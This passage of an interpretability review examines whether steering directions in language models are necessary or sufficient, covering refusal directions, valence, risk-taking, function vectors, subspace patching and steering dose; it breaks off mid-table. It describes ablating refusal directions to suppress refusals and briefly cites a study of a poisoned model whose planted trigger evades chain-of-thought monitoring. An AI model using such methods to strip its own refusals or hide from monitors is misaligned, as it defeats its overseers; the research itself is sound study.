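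About 10 percent of the connections recovered 85 percent of the effect. For any two vectors, roughly 90 percent or more of the smaller circuit also appeared in the larger one. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of another, while a random circuit twice as large carried less than 10 percent of it. The vectors acted mainly by changing the information that attention heads pass along. Preventing them from changing which tokens the heads attend to reduced the steering effect by only about 9 percent.

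This is a good explanation of how dissimilar vectors can each be sufficient, but it is less informative about necessity. Cheng and colleagues traced the effects of vectors that they had added or subtracted at one layer, which does not show how the model arrives at a refusal without steering or how ablation affects that process.

In the AND unit, removing either input stops the behavior, but adding enough of one input can start it without the other. Two directions that feed the same unit in this way could therefore each pass both the necessity and sufficiency tests, if enough of each is added.

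The cone experiments may have used large doses. Wollschläger and colleagues add each direction at the full length of the difference-in-means vector v, but the natural gap between harmful and harmless prompts along a unit direction b is only b·v. For four perpendicular directions, the squares of these gaps add up to at most the squared length of v. At least one gap is therefore no more than half the length of v, so the dose along that direction is at least twice the natural gap.

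They also trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to v. The natural gap along such a direction is zero at the layer and token where v was computed, so the direction can't account for the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts there. In the earlier two-dimensional example, v is (3, 4) and the perpendicular unit vector is (0.8, −0.6). The harmful average (8, 4) and the harmless average (5, 0) both have a component of 4 along it, so removing that component shifts both averages equally and leaves their difference unchanged.

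Removing the direction might still stop refusal, because later parts of the model may depend on a background level of activation along it that both kinds of prompts normally supply. Ablation may reduce the activation far below that level. Work that treats refusal as an affine function of the activation addresses this by measuring from a reference point other than zero. Alternatively, the direction may distinguish the two kinds of prompts at some other layer, even though it is perpendicular to v at one layer. Ablating the direction at every layer does not show which explanation is correct.

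Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether the perpendicular directions affect each other. They removed one direction and tracked the cosine between the activations and the other direction through the layers. The cosine fell in the later layers, whichever direction they removed. Removing one direction therefore also weakened the other, which would help explain why each seems necessary. However, a cosine can also fall because the activation has grown in other directions, so the raw components would be useful too.

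They then searched for directions without this interaction. They call two directions *representationally independent* if removing either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer, and they added a loss that penalizes any change. They found several such directions, each with a weaker effect than the last, which resolves most of the puzzle in this case. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together kept reducing refusal, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not have the same effect. Each independent direction behaves like an input that contributes part of the total, so it is necessary in the weak sense that refusal declines without it.

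Wollschläger and colleagues interpret the independent directions as separate mechanisms. That may be right, but a single later component can still read two directions that do not affect each other, as a component that sums two coordinates reads both (1, 0) and (0, 1). They also trained their directions to produce answers and refusals that they had generated by ablating or adding the difference-in-means direction. Cheng and colleagues likewise used their difference-in-means vector to generate some of the responses that they trained their other two vectors on. All of these trained vectors learned partly to imitate the effects of the original one, so it is not surprising that they act on the same behavior, perhaps through the same components. If a model had another way to refuse that the original direction doesn't affect, neither method would have been likely to find it.

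## Why can adding a direction produce a behavior that does not normally depend on it?

Adding a direction can affect a model's output through a pathway that ordinary prompts don't activate. The added vector can also be far larger than any natural change, or represent something besides the concept the direction is named after. Any of these can make the direction look sufficient for a behavior even though removing it changes little.

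### A valence direction in a maze

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, ran both tests on a direction for valence, meaning how good or bad an outcome is. Their main model, Qwen3 4B, moves through a text maze for fifteen turns. At a fixed point, an unavoidable wind carries it to a square that either adds or subtracts 15 points. In one version of each maze, the text includes a warning three turns earlier of where the wind will take the model. The other version has no warning. The warning changes the model's information but not the wind's effect.

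Li and colleagues computed the difference between the mean activations for good and bad outcomes, using activations from after the wind. They used 198 maze layouts to choose the layer and token position, and kept 102 others for testing.

A bad warning changed about 41 percent of the model's moves before the wind, and a good one about 24 percent. To test sufficiency, Li and colleagues measured how far a bad warning shifts the activations along the direction, and added that shift in runs without a warning. This changed 3.8 percent of moves, while eight random directions of equal size changed at most 1 percent each, so the effect is small but specific to the direction.

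The necessity test removed the direction in runs with a warning and measured how much the model's moves still differed depending on whether the warning gave good or bad news. The difference was 0.313 without the edit, 0.303 with the direction removed and 0.314 with a random direction removed. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.07 either way, so the removal had no detectable effect on the difference. It changed 8.2 percent of individual moves, compared with about 0.5 percent for a random direction.

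The two results are more consistent than they seem. Adding the direction at its natural size changed about a tenth as many moves as a bad warning did, and removing it reduced the difference by about 3 percent. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but both suggest that the direction contributes little. The results conflict sharply only when the added shift is larger. Three times the natural shift changed about 21 percent of moves, and six times changed about 50 percent, more than the warning itself did. A researcher who tested only the largest shift could have concluded that this direction accounts for the whole effect of the warning.

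Li and colleagues then trained the model on mazes with reinforcement learning, which rewards moves that lead to more points, and repeated the tests. This time they removed directions at three layers and measured the total variation distance between the model's move probabilities after good and bad warnings, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Model | Distance without removal | Distance with removal | Reduction |
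|---|---|---|---|
| Before maze training | 0.239 | 0.235 | 1.8% |
| After maze training | 0.113 | 0.091 | 19.3% |

Part of the increase in the last column comes from the smaller starting distance, but the absolute reduction also grew about fivefold, from 0.004 to 0.022. The direction became much better at predicting how many points the model would still collect. The policy seems to have become more dependent on the direction, though four fifths of the effect remained after removal and the comparison comes from one training run. If further training can change how much a model depends on a direction, a necessity result applies only to the version of the model tested.

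The null result before training has other possible explanations. Li and colleagues edited only the current token at one or three layers, so the model could have recovered the warning from earlier tokens. The removal may also have been incomplete, or later components may have compensated for it.

The result was less extreme in Gemma 3 4B. Adding the direction at its natural size changed about 14 percent of moves, compared with roughly 60 percent for the warning. Removing it reduced the difference between good and bad warnings from about 0.51 to 0.45. For the removal test, Li and colleagues set the component to its average level in runs without a warning. Setting it to zero, as ordinary directional ablation does, changed about half of all moves, so it would have disrupted much more than the response to the warning.

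### Another route to the same behavior

Adding a direction can produce a behavior that normally depends on other inputs, because any one of several inputs can be enough to cause it. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found several directions that change the same behavior. They built steering vectors for risk-taking in nine ways and tested them on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models played two games, one where they chose how many cards to turn over and one where they chose how many times to pump up a balloon. In both, going further earns more but risks a loss. The models also answered questionnaires about personality and willingness to take risks.

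Kocielnik and colleagues scaled each vector to one standard deviation of the natural activations along it. They added the vector once, subtracted it once, and took the difference between the two results. They computed the same difference for random directions, and counted an effect only if the vector's difference was more than 3.5 of their standard deviations from their average.

Vectors made from the model's own choices had the largest effect on its behavior, with a median of 42.1 units. They were computed by contrasting the model's activations in situations where it tended to take more risk with those where it tended to take less. Vectors made from task instructions, such as "Take maximum risks", had a median effect of 6.2 units. Vectors made from descriptions of personality or of a risk-taking person were sufficient to change how the model described itself on the questionnaire in 31 of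 40 measurements, but they did not change its behavior in any of 40.

The instruction vectors and choice vectors that moved behavior were largely separate. Kocielnik and colleagues removed from each vector everything it shared with the other kind, and 92 percent of the effect remained. When they also removed the other kind's directions from the model's activations at every layer and token, the instruction vectors kept 61 percent of their effect and the choice vectors kept 40 percent. The vectors start out different but partly depend on each other's directions later in the model. Similarly, the refusal vectors had low cosine similarity with one another but acted through much the same circuit.

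The study measures how much of a steering effect remains, but does not show which of these directions the unsteered model uses to choose how many cards to turn. Still, if at least two separate directions can each make a model take more risks, it would not be surprising if the model kept taking risks after one was removed.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a much broader claim, that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents. For small pushes, the change in a model's output scores is approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive each score is to each coordinate of the activation. If n is a vector with Jn = 0, then

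J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

so v + n steers the model just as v does, even though it may point in quite a different direction. The algebra is sound wherever such an n exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that there are many, because outputs tend to be sensitive to only a small number of directions.

Their experiment supports the claim less well. They steered two models toward formality, politeness and humor, and found that random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector were, by themselves, 95 to 100 percent as effective as the steering vector. But a vector with Jn = 0 should do nothing by itself, and random directions did very little in the maze. Perhaps neither kind of vector changed the scores much, since the scores came from simple rules based on word choice, sentence length and style. The risk-taking results are better evidence that several directions can produce one behavior.

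### A push larger than any natural change

One way to compare a push with natural variation is to compute

relative dose = size of the push ÷ size of a typical natural change at the same layer and token.

Li and colleagues define "typical natural change" as the average shift that a warning causes along the direction, while Kocielnik and colleagues use the standard deviation along it. In the worked example from the first section, the natural gap along the direction was 5. If the two groups are equally large and nothing else varies, the standard deviation is 2.5. A push of one standard deviation then covers half of the natural gap, so the size of a "dose of 1" depends on the definition used.

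Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested how much the effect of adding a *function vector* depends on the vector's size. A function vector is the average output of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. For translation, a prompt might list ten English words with their Spanish equivalents, followed by a new English word. Shih and colleagues also made shuffled prompts, which pair the same words incorrectly. Adding the function vector to the model's activations on a shuffled prompt can make the model translate the new word correctly.

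One explanation is that the vector recreates the state the model reaches when it reads the correct examples. If so, copying in the activation from the correct prompt should also produce the behavior, and the vector should still produce it when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on 64 new prompts per model. The task was changing verbs from present to past tense for Qwen2.5 7B and translating from English to Spanish for Llama 3.1 8B.

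They scored each edit by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. As a reference, they used the gain from copying the correct prompt's activation into the last token at the chosen layer and every later layer. A score of 1 equals that gain, and a negative score means the edit favored the wrong answer.

| Edit at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
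| Function vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector for a different task, same full size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same full size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

At full size, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues scaled them to the length of the whole natural change, they had almost no effect. This test favored finding an effect, because the whole change is at least as long as the part of it that lies along the function vector.

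The table also shows why a random direction is a weak control. In Qwen, a vector built for another task did better than the function vector, even though the function vector did three times as well as a random direction. With only the random control, that result would usually count as evidence that the function vector's direction matters. In Llama, only the vector built for the tested task worked, so its direction clearly mattered, but it still had to be added at an unnaturally large magnitude.

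The natural-sized edits might have failed for a simpler reason. Shih and colleagues added the vectors at an early layer, before the layers whose heads supplied them. At that point, the last token may not yet contain much information about the task, and later attention steps can still read the shuffled examples. The experiment therefore shows only that successful steering did not restore a natural task state at this layer, not that these models lack one. It also covers only one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there.

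Two further tests suggest that the added vector does not quickly produce a lasting task state. Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. In the second test, prompts assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels. The unsteered models usually followed the assignment, but the effect of steering did not follow it when the labels switched roles, so the vector was not simply making the model give the correct answer.

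### An edit that the model computes with

Shih and colleagues contrast these vectors with an edit that does seem to change the model's internal state. They trained Qwen2.5 Coder 7B to track a series of moves by writing the resulting state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the activation at the token where the model had just written it, without changing the text.

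The next move shows whether the model uses the new value. Suppose the edit changes the bit from 0 to 1. If the next move flips the bit, a model that computes from the edited state should write 0. If the next move leaves the bit alone, the model should write 1. A vector that merely favors the answer 0 would produce 0 in both cases.

Shih and colleagues ran this test under two sets of rules, using cases where the original and edited states lead to different answers. The model's next bit matched the answer for the edited state in 80 percent of cases under one set and 91 percent under the other. Equally complex edits in random directions produced a match in about 2 percent of cases. When they kept the edited state and changed the upcoming move, the answer usually changed with the move.

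In another control, Shih and colleagues copied in an activation from a real occurrence of the other state, which had originally led to a different next bit. Under the first set of rules, the model followed the current move in 80 percent of cases and the copied activation's original continuation in 20 percent. The activation therefore supplied a state rather than a stored answer. They call the part they edited a *register*, a place where the model keeps a value and later reads it.

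They also built a function vector for the same model and the first set of rules. It produced the intended next bit in 64 percent of cases, a little less often than the register edit. But the median cosine between the two edits was only 0.25, and at most 13 percent of the function vector's squared length lay in the register's subspace. Judged by output scores alone, the two edits would have seemed to do much the same thing. Later layers may nevertheless convert the function vector into a register edit.

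The register may be unusual because training created it. Models trained to give only the final answer did not show the effect, but Mistral 7B, from a second model family, did after the same step-by-step training. The test is also one of sufficiency, and the model seems to have another way of obtaining the bit without the edit. Under the first set of rules, blocking a single attention connection eliminated 94 percent of the edit's effect, but the model's ordinary predictions stayed about 80 percent correct.

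### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an edit can create a pathway that the model does not normally use. They study *subspace patching*, which replaces an activation's component along one direction with the component from another prompt:

h′ = h + (v̂ᵀh_source − v̂ᵀh) v̂

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with values h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

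y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output, so it is *dormant*. Only the third carries the number to the output.

Now take the direction v̂ = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant units, and patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

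1. The original activation is (1, 0, 1), and the source activation is (5, 0, 5).
2. Their components along v̂ are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
3. Adding 4/√2 times v̂ means adding (2, 2, 0), so the new activation is (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although the unit that normally carries the input still holds 1. Patching either of the other two units alone would not change the output, because the output does not depend on the disconnected unit and the dormant unit is 0 for both inputs. Patching along a direction that combines them does change it, because the disconnected unit determines the size of the change and the dormant unit passes it to the output.

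In the same network, adding the dormant direction (0, 1, 0) raises the output by 2, but ablating it has no effect because that unit is already 0. The dormant direction is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The combined direction v̂ is more misleading because it passes both tests. Projecting it out of (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which lowers the output from 1 to 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. This happens because ablation also forces the dormant unit to −0.5, a value it never has naturally.

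Directions computed as a difference in means are less prone to this problem, because a unit whose average is the same in both groups of prompts contributes nothing to the difference. For inputs of 5 and 1, the difference is (4, 0, 4), which has no dormant part. The risk is greater when researchers train a direction to have a particular effect on the output, since training can pick up anything that produces the effect.

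Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. They trained two directions to carry information about whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. One was in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, and the other was in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier research had found that the MLP contributes little to the task. Each score is the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that the patch removed. A score above 100 percent means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

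| What they patched | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation cannot affect its output. As in the small network, most of the trained direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. In the residual stream, removing the part that has no effect on the relevant attention heads made little difference.

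Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a token goes through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice. It also looks for subspaces whose values are nearly independent, so that combining values from two prompts is less likely to create an unnatural activation.

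In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about the geometry of a network's representations. They also argue that the test for disconnected parts can reject a genuine direction. In the small network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so 20 percent of the effect remains.

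This result depends on how one runs the test. Wu and colleagues leave (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length. If it is first scaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the patch brings the output to 5. According to a footnote in the reply, scaling would make the loss larger, but by the arithmetic it removes the loss. The illusory direction also passes the scaled test, because the output of a single-output network depends on only one line in its hidden space, and both directions reduce to that line. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works. GPT-2 is more informative, because the test gave very different results for the two directions trained there.

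Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They also point out that the main score can reach about 50 percent when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so a component still matters if patching it removes nearly half of the model's preference. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on recalling facts, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer.

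The MLP may contain two opposing signals that normally cancel out, and patching may separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because they could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is a good argument, since random weights cannot contain a mechanism that the model learned for the task. Either way, an edit can change the answer through an MLP whose overall contribution to it is small.

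### A direction mixed with a confound

A direction can also encode a second property that accompanied the concept in the prompts used to compute it. This second property, called a *confound*, may cause the steering effect. The instruction vectors in the risk-taking study are a likely example. One instruction was to flip as many cards as possible, so the resulting vector may have encoded "choose a large number" as well as "take risks".

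Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by removing twelve directions for wording, quantities, response format and similar cues from the steering vectors. The instruction vectors kept only 32 percent of their effect on behavior, mostly because of the removal of quantity cues, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74 percent. Increasing the steering strength did not restore a reliable effect for the instruction vectors. In this game, taking a risk means turning over more cards, so the procedure may also have removed part of the concept of risk. A game in which the riskier choice is the smaller number would help separate risk from quantity.

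The valence direction also seems to be a mixture, depending heavily on what the model had been told earlier as well as on how good the outcome was. When Li and colleagues computed it from runs with a warning and applied it to runs without one, it kept only 24 percent of its above-chance ability to separate good outcomes from bad. They did both after telling the model how its score had changed. They also edited transcripts of runs with a warning. Switching the warning between its good and bad versions slightly reversed the difference in the direction's readings, while switching the report of where the wind had carried the model reduced the difference by only 18 percent.

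A confound can make ablation fail while addition succeeds. Suppose a concept adds 3 to the coordinate that causes the behavior, and the prompts with the concept are also more formal, which adds 4 to another coordinate. The difference in means is then (3, 4). Adding it to an activation at (0, 0) supplies the full 3 units of the cause. An informal prompt with the concept has an activation at (3, 0), whose component along the unit direction (0.6, 0.8) is 1.8. Ablation therefore subtracts (1.08, 1.44) and leaves (1.92, −1.44). Almost two thirds of the cause remains, which may be enough to produce the behavior.

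For a formal prompt, (3, 4), ablation leaves (0, 0), which removes the cause of the behavior. The explanation therefore works only if the test includes prompts in which the concept or the confound occurs without the other. A confound cannot preserve the behavior for the average prompt in the set that produced the direction, because removing the difference in means makes the two groups' averages equal in every coordinate.

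A forum post from 2026 reports experiments on this problem with probes for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It compares difference-in-means directions with directions from logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe. According to the post, all of them steered their model, with larger doses having larger effects. The results of ablation varied much more:

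| Model and behavior | Difference in means: does ablation reduce the behavior? | Logistic regression: does ablation reduce the behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2, refusal | No, it rose by 3 percentage points | Yes |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Yes | No |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | No | No, at three of four training checkpoints |

Neither method was consistently better. The Mistral result for the difference in means is hard to interpret because that direction did not separate the two classes. Its AUROC, a measure of classification accuracy, was 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This seems to conflict with the post's statement that every probe reached at least 0.91.

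The post proposes a check for confounds that researchers can make before running the ablation. They find the direction along which activations vary most within each class, remove it from the data, and compute a new difference in means. If the cosine between the old and new directions is low, the original relied heavily on variation that has little to do with the difference between the classes. The cosine was 0.12 for Mistral and 0.54 for Gemma. In Llama, it was at least 0.92 for refusal and 1.00 for sycophancy. In Gemma, ablating the new direction reduced refusals by 17 percentage points, whereas ablating the old one had slightly increased them.

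The resulting protocol keeps the original direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and otherwise uses the new one. It then removes the chosen direction at every token and computes a 95 percent confidence interval for the change in behavior. If the interval includes zero or the change goes the wrong way, the protocol rejects the direction. In 22 tests, it accepted 17 directions and rejected 5.

The Gemma result is encouraging, but the cutoff of 0.80 came from the same data. No cosine fell between 0.55 and 0.92, so the data cannot show where in that range the cutoff should be. Because the data cover only four model families and two behaviors, the post's author is least confident that the cutoff will work for other behaviors. The ablation is the more dependable part of the protocol because it directly tests whether the behavior changes.

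## Why can adding a direction fail where removing it succeeds?

Adding a direction does nothing if the behavior also needs something that neither the prompt nor the model supplies, or if the direction's effect has already reached its maximum. But an addition test has many settings, and a poor choice of layer, token or strength can also produce no effect. Poor settings seem to be a much more common cause of failure than the other two, so one unsuccessful attempt to induce a behavior is very weak evidence that the direction can't induce it.

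### Directions that need a second condition

One of the clearest examples of an AND gate in a real model comes from *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests whether models that answer questions about images abstain when they should. On control questions, adding a direction for abstaining raised the abstention rate from 11 to 54 percent under a "guided" prompt, but only from 0 to 1 percent under the standard prompt. On questions that called for abstention, subtracting the direction under the standard prompt lowered the rate from 10 to 4 percent. The direction therefore looks necessary but not sufficient under the standard prompt, and the guided prompt seems to supply the missing condition.

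*TRAPSBench* attributes the small effect of adding the direction under the standard prompt to a hard limit on abstaining, and rejects the simpler explanation that this prompt just makes abstaining less likely from the start. The average rates are consistent with either explanation. Under the guided prompt, adding the direction multiplied the odds of abstaining by about 9.5, from 0.11/0.89 to 0.54/0.46. If the rate under the standard prompt started at 0.1 percent, which rounds to 0, multiplying its odds by 9.5 would raise it to about 1 percent, which is the observed rate. Better evidence for a limit is that abstention on control questions never exceeded 5 percent under the standard prompt at any dose.

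The second condition can also lie in the model's weights. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model drops one line of thought and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They computed a difference-in-means direction from the activations of the base model Llama 3.1 8B. Adding this direction to a version of the model trained for reasoning reliably caused backtracking, but adding it to the base model never did. A vector computed from the reasoning model also failed to cause backtracking in the base model. The base model has the direction but apparently lacks the later step that turns it into backtracking.

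Ward and colleagues did not ablate the direction, so their experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning model needs it to backtrack. They suspect it is one of several triggers, because the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is absent and often doesn't when it is present.

The most literal case is in *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* (2026), where a set of directions was jointly necessary for a model's response to a planted trigger. In 217 trials without the trigger, those directions never induced the response, but copying the full activations often did.

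It is rare for removing a direction to work while adding it does nothing. In the Gemma 2 2B example described earlier, adding the direction for unknown names had some effect, though a weaker one than removing it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) runs both tests on each example, which gives a hint of how often a direction is necessary but not sufficient. In one test on models that process images, restoring the selected concept directions recovered about 85 percent of answers, but the directions were both necessary and sufficient in only 15 percent of examples. If both figures cover the same examples, the directions were sufficient but not necessary in about 70 percent of them, and necessary but not sufficient in at most 15 percent.

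The other real cause is saturation. Suppose a later component responds to a direction only up to a level of 3, and the test prompts already reach that level. Removing the direction lowers the response from 3 to 0, but adding more of it changes nothing. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) notes that models are often easier to steer one way than the other. Saturation could explain this, but so could several other things. Measuring the activation along the direction and the rate of the behavior before the edit would show whether there was room for an increase.

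### A vector from the wrong token or layer

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) show in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* that a failed test can easily look like a real limit. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. For each concept, they compared prompts with and without an opening instruction, such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage. All the prompts ended with the same four formatting tokens, which introduce the model's reply, and a steering vector can come from the activations at any of these four tokens.

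An earlier method always used the third token and succeeded for 49.3 percent of concepts. Davarmanesh and colleagues chose, at each layer, the token with the most attention to the instruction, which raised the success rate to 78.2 percent. They then also used attention to improve the training labels and select the layers. This raised the rate to about 95 percent and showed that more than 200 seemingly unsteerable concepts could be steered.

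No single token was best for every kind of concept. For fears, the success rate was 74.5 percent with the first token and 10.3 percent with the third. For moods, it was 72.5 percent with the first and 99.0 percent with the third. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also found that vectors averaged over the prompt and the answer worked partly because they contained a component that also appears at the boundary before the answer. Removing that component reduced steering success by 8 to 22 percentage points.

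A failure with one vector is therefore evidence against that vector, but another direction in the model might still work. If researchers switch to a better vector, they also need to repeat the ablation, because the earlier result applies only to the old one.

The effect of removing a direction also depends on the layer. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, computed directions that separate harmful from harmless spoken requests. In Qwen2.5 Omni, such a direction separated them almost perfectly at both layer 8 and layer 16. They scored refusal by comparing how likely the model was to begin its response with phrases such as "I'm sorry" and with phrases such as "Sure". Removing the direction lowered this score by 0.10 at layer 8 and by 7.10 at layer 16.

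Foo and Lee also added the direction to harmless requests at layer 16, with a dose equal to the natural gap, and the score rose by 7.24. With the same layer, a natural dose and a continuous score, the two tests agreed almost exactly. The size of the effect is less certain because the harmless requests came from templates. When they recomputed the direction using naturally worded harmless requests, the effect of ablation shrank to 1.79.

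Some parts of a layer are easier to steer than others. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from abandoning correct answers when a user objects. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe on the residual stream detected this behavior with up to 99.6 percent accuracy. Yet steering the residual stream with the probe's direction raised the model's accuracy after the objection only from 42.6 to 46.9 percent. This was not much better than steering the MLPs with a random direction, which gave 45.1 percent. Steering a few attention heads raised accuracy to 53.6 percent.

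### Too small or too large a dose

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses for 150 concepts and 50 prompts, using three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. A judge model labeled each response as a success, as too weak if the concept was missing, or as too strong if the response no longer addressed the prompt coherently. As the steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell.

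The range of α that worked varied widely between concepts and less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in α took responses from too weak to incoherent, so a coarse search could miss every value that worked. In two of the models, vectors from a linear probe needed an α roughly 20 times as large as difference-in-means vectors did for a similar effect.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain part of this curve with a simplified model that has no layers after the edit. Adding αv then changes each token's output score by αs, where s is a fixed number for that token. If the token's original probability was p, its new probability is proportional to

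p × e^(αs).

A token becomes more likely only while its s is higher than the average s of all the tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. But steering raises that average, which eventually overtakes almost every token. Suppose the model chooses between a neutral word and two words related to joy:

| Dose α | Neutral word (s = 0) | "happy" (s = 1) | "joy" (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
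| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

In a test that counted only "happy", steering would appear to raise the concept's probability at a dose of 2 and lower it at 6, even though the combined probability of the two joy words rises throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their model, the probability of the whole target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the dose increases. Experiments on eleven real models mostly matched this result, though in some cases large doses made the models produce punctuation.

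A small addition can have a real effect that sampling misses, because a concept's probability rises along an S-shaped curve that starts out flat. If steering raises the probability from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, a hundredfold increase, there is still about a 60 percent chance that none of 50 sampled responses will show the concept. Output scores would reveal the change. If the added vector is very large, it dominates the activations once the model's normalization steps rescale them, and the output stops depending on the prompt.

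Some behaviors switch abruptly at a certain strength, so a test at half that strength would find nothing. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), adding a language direction to Qwen3 4B made it answer English prompts in Chinese, but only once α reached about 30. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) describes a neuron that changes how a model reads an arithmetic operator. The model kept adding until the strength passed a threshold, then switched cleanly to multiplying, and its output collapsed at still higher strengths.

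Searching over ever larger doses risks the false positives described earlier, so it is best to search within the natural range. A direction that fails at every dose up to the natural gap isn't sufficient at natural doses, even if a push ten times as large works. A failure at one arbitrary α is harder to interpret.

### Damping in later layers

Later layers can also cancel part of an added vector before it affects the output. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added concept vectors to Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much of the difference from an unedited run still lay along the added vector at each later layer. This component decayed exponentially. Since layers only add to the residual stream, later layers must have written in the opposite direction.

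They also tested whether the model could tell which of ten sentences had received the vector. Its accuracy reached 88 percent when they added the vector at layer 2, but was no better than chance when they added it at layer 11 or later. They attribute the late failures both to damping and to having too few layers left to process the signal. The second explanation seems stronger, because a vector added at layer 20 passes through far fewer layers than one added at layer 2, so damping would weaken it less.

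An added vector can still affect the model's answer after the vector has decayed. In a version with five sentences, the researchers added the vector at layer 2 and tried to read the model's answer from each later layer. Accuracy rose from 28 percent at layer 4 to 72 percent at layer 20, even as the vector was fading. The model had apparently passed the information on in another form. To tell whether damping explains a failed addition, researchers would need to measure how much of the vector is left at the layer where the behavior depends on it, then restore the lost part there and see whether the behavior appears.

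### Vectors that work on only some prompts

An average effect near zero can hide large increases and decreases. If steering raises a score by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average is zero, even though steering changed the score on every prompt. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this in Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about different behaviors. Steering increased the target behavior on average, but it moved the score the wrong way for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 percent in the most reliable set to 50 percent in the least reliable.

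Each vector was a difference in means, and steering worked better when the individual differences it averaged pointed in similar directions. When those differences point in dissimilar directions, a failed addition may mean that the behavior has no single direction, so the average describes few of the examples well. Researchers can check how similar the directions are before steering, and report the distribution of effects as well as the mean.

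A vector can also depend on the format of the prompts that produced it. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) computed function vectors (the task vectors described in the previous section) from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same task were almost perpendicular across these formats. The researchers also built "concept vectors" from different attention heads, chosen because their outputs for a task stayed similar across formats.

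They then tested both kinds of vector on prompts that gave examples of English opposites, followed by examples of translation into French. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favored the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2 percent. The table shows which token gained the most probability when they added a vector for opposites.

| Format that produced the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
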